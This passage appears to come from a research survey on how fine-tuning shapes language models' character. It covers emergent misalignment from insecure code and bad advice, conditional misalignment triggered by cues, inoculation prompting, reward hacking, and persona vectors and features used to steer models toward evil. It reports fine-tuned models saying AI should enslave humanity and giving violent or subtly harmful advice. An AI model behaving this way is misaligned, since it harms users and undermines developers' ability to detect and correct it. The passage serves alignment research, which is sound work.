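In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) rewarded the arguments behind moral verdicts. They took 156 dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*, and used a logic program to check that the two duties in each dilemma could not both be met. They posed every dilemma from five ethical standpoints, such as Kantian or utilitarian ethics, for a total of 780 prompts.

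For each prompt, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote eight arguments and compared all 28 pairs, judging each pair in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. The researchers converted the results into rewards and repeated the process as the model changed. They supplied no verdicts, but the reward depended partly on their detailed list of the qualities of a good argument.

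Training made the model more decisive. On 680 ambiguous moral scenarios from another dataset, reversing the order of the two options changed the model's verdict 14.3% of the time before training and 6.6% afterwards. Sharpening could produce this drop without changing the model's moral leanings. Suppose the model picks its favoured option with probability p each time, whatever the order. Two verdicts then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the drop would only require p to rise from about 0.92 to about 0.97.

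Other tests showed no matching improvement in judgement:

| Measure | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes with the order of options | 14.3 | 6.6 |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3 | 44.0 |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 |

The second row shows sycophancy, measured as how often the model agreed with both narrators when given each party's account of a personal conflict. The small change there is within noise, but the drop on fables is not. A larger model that re-scored the answers also found more acceptance of the user's framing. However, it put both rates above 50%, so the direction of that change is more reliable than its size.

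The training had mainly selected a writing style. Words such as "must" and "should" became more common, "because" became rarer, and the reward favoured necessity verbs above every other feature. A value should hold across situations, but the model became more consistent only when giving verdicts. When it compared arguments written by people, its preference depended on the order of the arguments in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

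The original model could also become consistent without any training. With four random examples from the same dataset in the prompt, its verdicts changed with the order only 4.3% of the time. With four carefully chosen examples, the rate fell to 2.1%, and sycophancy also fell, to 26.8%. Consistency was therefore very close to the surface, as measured by how easily a prompt brings it out. But the examples also raised acceptance of the user's framing, to 29.0% with the chosen ones and 81.4% with the random ones.

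De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues ran each version of the training only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. Two variants, one with invented dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, reproduced the gain in consistency but were somewhat more sycophantic than the main run.

### Motives that earn the same reward

The experiments with votes, coherence and tournaments support a limited form of the elicitation view. Label-free rewards can make a disposition more frequent or more stable when the model already shows it, but which dispositions they strengthen depends on what the reward can detect. A last-token vote can favour a minority behaviour if the responses that show it all end the same way, and a tournament can favour a confident style over a sound verdict. A model's most frequent behaviour is therefore only a rough guide to what training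 will strengthen.

None of these studies measures a motive. Refusals with different aims can end with the same apology and receive the same votes, and ICM works only with labels. The arguments in the moral tournament do contain reasons, but the prompts assigned the model an ethical standpoint to argue from. It earned rewards for Kantian reasoning about a dilemma in one prompt and for utilitarian reasoning about the same dilemma in another, so its reasons are poor evidence of any goal of its own.

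## How narrow fine-tuning changes a model's character broadly

Label-free rewards mostly strengthen behaviour that a model already shows fairly often, but fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can bring out behaviour the model almost never showed before, on subjects the examples never mention. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which *Nature* published in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

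### The insecure code experiment

Betley and colleagues paired 6,000 requests for help with Python with code that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the replies did not warn them about it. The researchers fine-tuned several chat models on these examples, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They then asked the models questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly or what they would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish.

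The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's summary of the article. It also gave misaligned answers to a particular set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, up from 0% before fine-tuning. In some answers it said that AI should enslave humanity, and in others it gave violent advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate rose to 65% when the questions looked more like coding tasks. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the Qwen model.

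Two control datasets narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned, so the cause was giving insecure code to people who hadn't asked for it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with bad advice on eight subjects, including health, car maintenance and mathematics. They also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never been through safety training. It became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version, so losing earlier safety training can't be the whole explanation.

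Harmless examples can also lead a model to give misaligned answers. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but a model trained on popular tastes did not.

### Why the change looks like selection

The examples show a model how to write insecure code but contain nothing about enslaving humanity, so the link between the two must come from what the model learned earlier. The persona selection model's explanation is that a character who would secretly give people unsafe code is probably malicious in other ways too.

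The conditioning formula also explains the result of the control in which users asked for insecure code. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to write insecure code that nobody requested, so consistent examples can soon make the malicious character the more probable of the two. But if a teacher asks for insecure code, a helpful character would supply it as readily as a malicious one, so even 6,000 examples leave the odds unchanged.

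The formula does not explain why the change is so broad, because an ordinary assistant with one bad habit would fit the examples just as well and seems more plausible at the start. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that training reaches the broad solution much more easily than the narrow one. If so, training favours the broad solution even if the narrow one was more plausible at the start. GPT-4o seems to have ended up with a mixture of the two, since it wrote insecure code about four times as often as it gave misaligned answers elsewhere.

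### Inoculation prompting

Tan and colleagues found a way to train on the same outputs while preventing most of the spread. They add an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to every training example, then remove it when they test the model. In a simple demonstration, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example, the model answered in English during testing but still often used capitals.

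Including the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." during fine-tuning nearly eliminated emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code, unusual tastes or reward hacking (passing a test without doing the task properly). The models trained on insecure code still wrote it when the instruction was absent. The content of the instruction mattered, since one that described a model whose code often has subtle errors worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention the errors failed.

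Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the outputs less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. Suppose a model gives an insecure reply a probability of 1/1,024, which is 10 bits of surprise. If the instruction raises the probability to 1/4, the surprise falls to 2 bits. If we view training as conditioning on the examples, they are weak evidence about the model's character without the instruction, because the instruction already explains the malice.

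A two-stage experiment partly supports this. The researchers first trained a Qwen model to answer in Spanish when told it was Bob and in capital letters when told it was Alice. They then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capital letters. "You are Bob" prevented the spread of Spanish about as well as a direct instruction, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capital letters.

*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a finding by Wichers and colleagues that inoculation works better when the instruction already elicits the trait strongly. But in its own tests, instructions often failed to elicit bad advice or broader misalignment before fine-tuning, perhaps because the models refused. If Tan and colleagues are right, such instructions should give poor protection.

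### Misalignment that standard tests miss

Inoculation makes the misaligned character rare in ordinary use, but a prompt can bring it back. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while training it on five kinds of bad advice. On average, it gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no instruction and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction restored. Some of that increase may be because the model was following the instruction, which was to be malicious.

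Dubiński and colleagues provide better evidence that the character survives. Their inoculated GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." The same prompt did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or a version trained on secure code.

Kwon and colleagues tried to predict which prompts would bring the misalignment back. For each prompt, they measured how similar the model's internal state just before it answered was to its average state on the training examples. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts of the prompts. This correlation doesn't show that the internal state causes the misalignment.

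The problem is not specific to inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues tested other ways of preventing or repairing misalignment, with questions in their usual form and with questions that resembled the training data:

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, usual questions (%) | Misaligned answers, similar to training data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, of which the 20% with fish are poisonous | GPT-4o | 0 | 1.4 to 8.7 on three questions about the sea |
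| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat replies | GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat replies | GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat replies | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.41 |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1 |

For the mixtures with insecure code, the only cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. Dubiński and colleagues call the result conditional misalignment. They suggest that fine-tuning changes a model's general tendencies and teaches it others tied to cues in the data. Good examples can reverse the general change without removing the tendencies tied to cues. With a cue, the model misbehaves as broadly as in the original experiment, including by giving harmful advice on subjects unrelated to code.

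The size of the effect varies a great deal. Mixing in good replies hid the misalignment but left it easy to trigger, even when four fifths of the data was benign. Training on good replies afterwards removed nearly all of it, leaving 0.41% of answers misaligned. After training on code requested for teaching, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time under the same kind of prompt, far less often than GPT-4.1.

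How quickly a model recovers is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues restored GPT-4o's alignment with about 200 benign examples. In *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model recovered after 40 examples of safe financial advice and then resisted a second round of bad advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again.

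Conditional misalignment makes starting frequency a less reliable measure of what a model is disposed to do, because a developer might sample thousands of ordinary conversations without using the cue that brings out the character. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites evidence from Riché and Warncke that inoculation with a fixed training instruction can make wanted traits, as well as unwanted ones, depend on that instruction.

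### Traits from fictional humans

In the experiments with code and advice, the assistant itself misbehaved in the training examples. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that an assistant can also pick up traits from human characters in stories. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write 6,000 short stories in which one person advises another. In 100 of them, the person asking for help insults the adviser, who then gives subtly harmful advice. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations with a rude user, compared with 0.9% for a model trained only on harmless stories. It gave no harmful advice in conversations with a polite user.

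Preferences spread too, even when no character stated them. In another set of stories, the adviser's body language suggested a liking or a dislike for spreadsheets, but the advice was always helpful. The researchers then asked the model, Kimi-K2.6, to choose between a spreadsheet task and giving emotional support. It chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time after stories where the adviser liked spreadsheets and 16% after stories where the adviser disliked them, compared with 43% after neutral stories. The liking also carried over to a less similar choice, which makes it closer to a value than a copied phrase would be. The model chose logic puzzles over finding comforting books or films 61% of the time, compared with 36% after neutral stories. The dislike had little effect on that choice, with the model picking logic puzzles 32% of the time.

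An assistant picks up a trait more often from characters who resemble it. The researchers trained a model on stories in which helpful advisers start talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive advisers start talking about crows. In other runs, they swapped the animals. The assistant showed the helpful adviser's habit in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive adviser's in about 10%. When an instruction made the assistant dismissive, it mostly showed the dismissive adviser's habit. Training had linked each habit to a kind of character, so the habit that appeared depended on the assistant's character.

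The results fit the idea that a model represents the assistant as one character among many, but they are harder to explain as selection. A story about two people is not direct evidence about who the assistant is, and probably no character in the pretraining text talked about bees whenever someone said "don't". Training gave an existing character a new habit, which is closer to creation. However, the stories were unusually uniform, and in a related test on a base model, transfer was substantially weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with text like that used in pretraining.

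### What governs the spread

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, asked whether the rate of a trait on the training subject predicts its rate on other subjects. They trained five models to give either unsafe or sycophantic advice and varied settings such as the learning rate and the amount of data. The two rates followed a nearly straight line after a probit transformation:

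Φ⁻¹(rate on another subject) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. If a model gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time, the line predicts unsafe advice on home repairs 31% of the time. At 84% the prediction is 54%, and at 98% it is 76%.

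For most pairs of subjects, models from different developers fell close to the same line relating how much a model learned about the training subject to how much that learning spread to the other subject. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mainly moved a model along this line, so reducing the spread also reduced what the model learned about the training subject. Training only the last three layers of the network limited the spread more effectively, with a slope of 0.37 from medical advice to home repairs, compared with 0.63 for the first three layers. Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained, as if flattery on every subject were one trait.

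The line predicts less well for a new model. When Mukherjee and colleagues left one model out of the fit and then predicted its rates, the line typically explained 94% of the variation for sycophancy but 67% for unsafe advice. All their subjects also involved giving advice, so going from one to another is a much smaller jump than going from insecure code to opinions about ruling the world.

Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually rose as a model fitted the narrow data more closely. They tried several learning-rate schedules, but none meaningfully reduced misalignment while fitting the data equally well. They also compared the scores of base models and fine-tuned models question by question. On the two larger sets of questions, the average correlation was about 0.3, so the base model's behaviour accounted for only around 9% of the variation in the fine-tuned model's scores. The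 network's internal response to a question before fine-tuning predicted more of the variation, between 20% and 50%. Part of that may be because some questions are more likely than others to elicit harmful answers.

### Equal rates with different behaviour

Most of these experiments reduce misalignment to a single rate, which can hide large differences in character. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, introduced a benchmark called EMERGE that measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and hostility to humans. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated how much of the possible increase took place:

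shift = (rate after − rate before)/(1 − rate before).

If a model's rate of deception rises from 50% to 75%, the shift is 0.5.

The eight questions from the original experiment measured the overall shift well but were poor at showing which behaviours changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 in at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the original questions, yet their discrimination shift was 0.18. Narrow fine-tuning therefore produces different mixtures of traits depending on the data and model, rather than simply turning on one evil character. A selection account has to explain these mixtures as different characters or as partial changes to one.

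Susceptibility also varied widely between models, from an average shift of 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may reflect poorer performance. The result for Qwen3.8-27B may depend on the training method, which left part of its unusual architecture unchanged. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

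### Why random rewards are different

In both emergent misalignment and the random-reward results, training brings out something it did not directly teach. But insecure code and bad advice are consistent evidence about the character who wrote them, while random rewards provide no such evidence. Fine-tuning on the same requests with good answers generally left models aligned, so the misalignment depended on the content of the answers. The experiments show that informative training can easily select a character, but they give no reason to expect uninformative training to select the same one.

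Wang and colleagues came closer to the mathematics experiments by using reinforcement learning. They trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on its own answers and rewarded inaccurate ones. This reward, a single number per answer, was enough to cause broad misalignment, which they take as a sign that the misaligned character is easy to specify. But the reward depended on whether the answer was wrong, so it consistently favoured characters who give bad advice. Shen and colleagues used random rewards on safety prompts, which favoured no character and barely changed resistance to jailbreaks.

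In these runs, a version of o3-mini without safety training became much more misaligned than the ordinary version. Supervised fine-tuning did not produce this difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it learns from its own answers, as it does with random and majority-vote rewards.

Dubiński and colleagues found a related difference when they used an inoculating instruction while training GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers. When the instruction was restored, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself and 21.6% if another model had written them. In DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, conditional misalignment increased as the training answers became less probable for the model. Training with label-free rewards uses only the model's own answers, so it should be less likely than training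 on outside examples to make a rare character common.

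## Whether the changed character was already represented in the model

If fine-tuning selects a malicious character, the model must already have been able to represent that character. The model's answers can't show whether it could, because an old character and a newly built one might give the same answers. Researchers have therefore compared the internal activity of models before and after fine-tuning. Some have found what look like parts of a malicious character learned in pretraining, while others have found changes that a simple switch of character doesn't explain.

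### How researchers locate a trait

At each layer of the network, a model represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers, its activations. We can treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. A persona vector is the direction for a character trait. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others introduced the method for chat models in 2025, and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted it to base models. They find the vector for "evil" in four steps:

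1. Write paired descriptions of a character called Alex, who sets out to harm people in one version and to help them in the other.
2. Have the model continue both versions in the same situations, such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet.
3. Keep the coherent continuations in which a second model detects the intended trait.
4. Average the activations over each group and subtract: v = h̄(evil) − h̄(kind).

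Both groups mention wallets and use English grammar, so these largely cancel out, and the difference mostly reflects the trait.

The vector can also be used to change what a model writes, which researchers call steering. While the model writes, they add a multiple of the vector to its activations h at one layer:

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖.

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the vector, μ is the typical length of the model's activations, and c sets the strength of the push. With c = 0.1, the push is a tenth as long as a typical activation. A negative c pushes against the trait. Lambert points out that this lets developers monitor and control a trait without retraining the model.

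Researchers must name a trait before they can compute its persona vector, but a sparse autoencoder can suggest traits that nobody thought to name. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is a feature, and researchers interpret it by reading the passages on which it is most active. One feature might be active on sarcasm and another on Python code.

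### A villain in the pretraining text

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations, using part of the model's pretraining data. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning it to give bad advice, picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most, and steered the model with each. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly was one they call the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In pretraining text, this feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

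This feature's activity also rose clearly when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. Visible misalignment required 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The conditioning view predicts that the feature will strengthen before behaviour changes, because the odds of a rare character can grow many times over before it becomes the most likely one.

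Wang and colleagues trained reasoning models with rewards for bad advice. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes took on another identity, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy persona", names that the reward could not have taught them.

However, the features don't all represent a single villainous character. Several of the ten strongest are related to sarcasm. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend breaking the law more often but didn't increase its factual errors, whereas steering with a satire feature did produce factual errors. None of the fine-tuned models misbehaved in quite the same way as a model steered with a single feature. This fits the varied mixtures of traits that Domingues and colleagues measured.

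GPT-4o became aligned again after training on a few hundred benign examples, which shows that its helpful character was still easy to recover. We can't infer much from this about whether the malicious character was in the model before the bad training, because a model might suppress a newly learned habit just as quickly. Some effects of the bad training also remained. A model retrained on correct health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than one retrained on secure code.

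### Tracing traits through pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for persona vectors in 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model. They could extract working vectors after just 0.22% of pretraining. Steering towards evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, but steering towards humour barely worked even at the end. The vectors may exist even earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent text.

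Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the finished chat model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues then compared how strongly the vectors affected the model after each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the effect of the impoliteness vector. Preference optimization accounted for most of the drop in the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the stage most like the mathematics experiments, added little to this drop, but it came last, after preference optimization had already weakened the effects. These measurements show how far researchers could push the model towards a trait, not how often the model showed the trait on its own.

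Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining lays down a direction for each trait and that post-training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses it. Three of their results make this conclusion less secure:

- The earliest vectors have a cosine of about 0.3 with the final ones, which is an angle of about 73 degrees. A push along an early vector moves the activations only 0.3 times as far along the final one. This may be enough to steer the model, but the two directions are far from identical.
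- In the finished base model, vectors for evil taken from character descriptions, dialogues and stories had cosines below 0.5 with each other, yet they generally worked on all three kinds of text. Many directions can apparently make a model write evil text, so an early vector that still works needn't be the one the model now uses.
- In Apertus-8B, a second open model, vectors for evil from the first 13 trillion of about 15 trillion pretraining tokens had almost no effect on the finished chat model. Early vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly still worked.

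The assistant's own character also seems to build on characters the base model already represented. Marks and colleagues cite Lu and others on an "Assistant Axis", a direction that separates the assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

### Which documents activate the features

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to find out what kind of text such features come from. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or computer security, which made 17 to 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions misaligned. From the features that became more active, they chose 126 that looked relevant, and steering with 25 of these caused misalignment. Steering Gemma 3 27B with one feature made 62% of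 its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Steering with features chosen at random from those that became more active almost never caused misalignment.

The researchers then searched a million web documents for those that most activated 23 of the harmful features. The feature from Gemma 3 responded to fiction and role-playing about villains. Others were most active on accounts of domination and coercive control, or on ironic and mocking prose. Many of the documents were blogs, opinion posts and fan pages about fictional characters.

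This search can't show that the documents taught the models these features. A feature for villains is active on any text about villains, whichever passages the model learned it from. The four models' pretraining data is also not public, so Vetter and colleagues searched an open collection instead.

They got closer to a causal test by fine-tuning three of the models on documents from the search. The models mostly became incoherent rather than misaligned, even after the researchers tidied the documents and paired them with suitable questions. The highest rate of misalignment was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers based on the documents, misalignment in Gemma 3 rose to 10.4%, with less than 10% of answers incoherent. The rate was 4.0% when the new questions and answers were based on random documents.

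The subject matter of the documents therefore contributes to misalignment, but the form of the examples matters too. Vetter and colleagues can't tell whether the effect of form comes from the question-and-answer format or from the phrasing of model-written text. They suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the role of assistant rather than creating a new one.

### Harm that depends on distance from the training data

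Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that fine-tuning switches on a general evil character. They argue that harmful behaviour spreads from the training examples to whatever the model already represents as similar. They took 822 real chatbot questions that a model could answer harmfully and recorded the model's activations on each before fine-tuning. The distance of a question from the training data is

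distance = 1 − cos(activations on the question, average activations on the training prompts).

They then fine-tuned the model, scored how harmful its answers were, and repeated this for 12 combinations of models and datasets. Questions closer to the training data got more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07, so the pattern isn't just because some questions invite more harmful answers.

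The correlation of −0.73 is across groups of up to 20 questions. Averaging within groups removes much of the variation between individual questions, so distance probably predicts the harmfulness of a single answer less well. Li and colleagues also report the result for the layer with the strongest correlation, although the pattern held across many layers. For the three datasets of bad advice, questions close to the training data tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more room to say something harmful. The insecure code dataset did not have this problem.

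Two other experiments by Li and colleagues show how much the results depend on the training data. In one, they rewrote bad medical advice as Python functions and insecure code as advice. The content stayed the same, but misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. The other tested an earlier finding by Soligo and others that models trained on different bad data end up with nearly the same internal direction for misalignment. The directions from medical and financial advice were similar in an OLMo model (average cosine 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were nearly orthogonal (cosine −0.04).

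The OLMo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. If both datasets had activated the same character through the same direction, removing either model's direction should have reduced misalignment. The result doesn't rule out that each dataset brought out a different character, as the separate features for toxicity and sarcasm would allow.

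Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with prompts that make a model act evil. The table shows the correlation between a question's distance from the insecure code data and the harmfulness of the answer, this time for 2,000 unfiltered chatbot questions.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
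| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Average | −0.75 | −0.08 | 0.43 |

On average, only fine-tuning produced a clear negative correlation, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that the model has not simply adopted an evil persona. But the correlation under evil instructions varied widely between models, and in OLMo it was almost exactly the same as after fine-tuning.

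The comparison also tests only a character that appears everywhere. The instruction to be evil is present in every conversation, so there is little reason to expect its effect to fade with distance from the code data. A model that learns a character from examples may also learn when that character appears, as in the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found. It would then show the character more often in conversations that resemble the training data. The distance pattern is therefore evidence against a complete change of character, but not against a partial or conditional one.

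Distance also fails to predict some changes. When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of a question, its meaning stayed the same but the harmfulness of the answers varied widely. Distance had almost no correlation with this variation, while a direction they fitted to the activations before fine-tuning had correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

### Characters that become coarser and less stable

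If fine-tuning only changed which character the assistant plays, the model should still be able to play other characters as well as before. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) tested this by having models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people, such as a Himalayan tour guide. Each model rated 30 items from 0 to 5, ten times per character. The paper compared four original models with versions fine-tuned on either insecure or secure code.

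Training on insecure code made GPT-4o's answers more extreme. The model chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Its answers also became less repeatable. Costa and Vicente measure consistency as 1 divided by the typical spread of repeated answers. Consistency fell by an average of 75% with insecure code, which means the spread grew about fourfold. It also fell by 60% with secure code, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning in general.

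Training on insecure code and training on secure code differed more clearly in the kind of instability they produced. In GPT-4o, repeated answers to the same item by the same character varied by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases after insecure code and in only 2 after secure code. A general loss of ability doesn't seem to be the cause, since none of the four models did detectably worse on a broad knowledge test, and GPT-4o made no errors on a simple task that also required a one-number answer.

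Costa and Vicente call this persona-model collapse, meaning that the model gets worse at telling characters apart and keeping them consistent. The evidence that characters become less consistent is better than the evidence that they become more alike. In fact, different characters' average answers moved 70% further apart after training on insecure code, probably because more of those averages were at the ends of the scale.

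The evidence that characters become more alike comes mainly from inside one model, Qwen3-235B. Costa and Vicente recorded its activations for 1,000 characters and calculated the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the differences between characters occupy:

PR = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along direction i. If ten directions have equal variance, the ratio is 10. If one of two directions has 90% of the variance, the ratio is 1.2. After training on insecure code, the ratio at the final layer was 10.5% below that of the original model, a drop about 7 points larger than with secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, however, the difference between the two was only half a point, and each version comes from a single training run. Both kinds of training had also badly damaged this model's coherence on open-ended questions.

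A change in the assistant's character alone would not explain these results, because shifting every character in the same direction leaves the participation ratio unchanged. The questionnaire answers also don't look like a villain's. When the original models played toxic characters, they rated care and fairness low. When most of the models trained on insecure code answered without playing a character, they rated both highly, along with nearly everything else. But Costa and Vicente say that collapse can accompany the selection of a darker character.

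### From a representation to a disposition

By the graded measures of latency, evil was well represented in OLMo-3 but had a very low starting frequency. Without steering, the finished base model's continuations scored an average of 1.6 out of 100 for evil, although the model had a working vector for the trait from early in pretraining. Steering raised the score by about 13 points.

Steering also shows only that a feature can cause a behaviour, not that fine-tuning causes it in the same way. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, the features whose activity rose most during fine-tuning were not generally the ones that could cause the most misalignment. The evidence that fine-tuning works through a feature is stronger when subtracting that feature from a misaligned model also restores good behaviour. This worked for the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o and for some features in the open models,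 but not reliably for several others that could cause misalignment.

Marks and colleagues warn that reused features may be easier to find, and that warning applies to these methods. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pretraining data, so its dictionary contains concepts useful for pretraining text. If fine-tuning built a new direction, the autoencoder would represent it as a mixture of old features or leave it out. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows only which existing features become stronger or weaker. Persona vectors have a similar limit, because researchers start from a trait they can already describe.

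A crosscoder can in principle find new concepts. It builds one dictionary for two models but gives each feature a separate direction in each model. If a feature's direction has near-zero length in the base model but not in the chat model, chat training seems to have introduced the feature. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the original crosscoder makes the opposite mistake from the autoencoder and labels old concepts as new. Its training penalty on long directions can shrink a weak but real direction in the base model to zero. The crosscoder can also describe one shared concept with different features in the two models.

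In a small Gemma model, most of the 3,176 features that looked specific to chat had these problems. When Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active at once, they found features that seemed specific to the chat model. Some activated on false information or personal questions, and others on different reasons to refuse a request. Chat training therefore probably builds some new representations, including some related to the assistant's conduct.

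Narrow fine-tuning is harder to study in this way because it changes so little. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) explain that a standard crosscoder can activate only a few features at once and uses them for what the two models share. Their version reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models, and only these can account for the change in activations. It found features that control the trained behaviour in ten fine-tuned models, including emergently misaligned ones. But a feature found in the reserved part isn't necessarily new. An old feature that has only grown stronger could end up there too, because the shared features can't account for any of the change. One way to check is to steer the model from before fine-tuning with the feature's direction. If that already produces the behaviour, the direction can't be wholly new.

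### Findings that both sides can accept

The two sides' accounts overlap. Li and colleagues measure distance in the activations of the model before fine-tuning, so their account also depends on representations formed in earlier training. Both sides can accept that these representations help determine where harmful behaviour spreads, and that researchers can increase or reduce that behaviour by steering a given model along the right direction. They can also accept that the right direction depends on the training data, and that a misaligned model is more malicious in some contexts than in others.

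Researchers still dispute whether "character" is a useful unit of explanation. If a model trained to give bad advice also becomes malicious on other subjects, a character explains why those traits appear together. It explains less well why the same training content has a much weaker effect in another format, or why a model becomes less consistent in every role it plays. The evidence best fits a mixed account in which most components of the changed character come from pretraining, while fine-tuning links them to the assistant and to certain kinds of prompt, and weakens some of the distinctions between characters.

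On this reading, the traits were latent but the resulting assistant was partly new. Comparing activations can't show how much particular pretraining documents contributed to the traits. Researchers would have to add or remove such documents from the training data to find out, and Vetter and colleagues did not have the computing budget for that.

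## How pretraining text and fine-tuning data set expressed values

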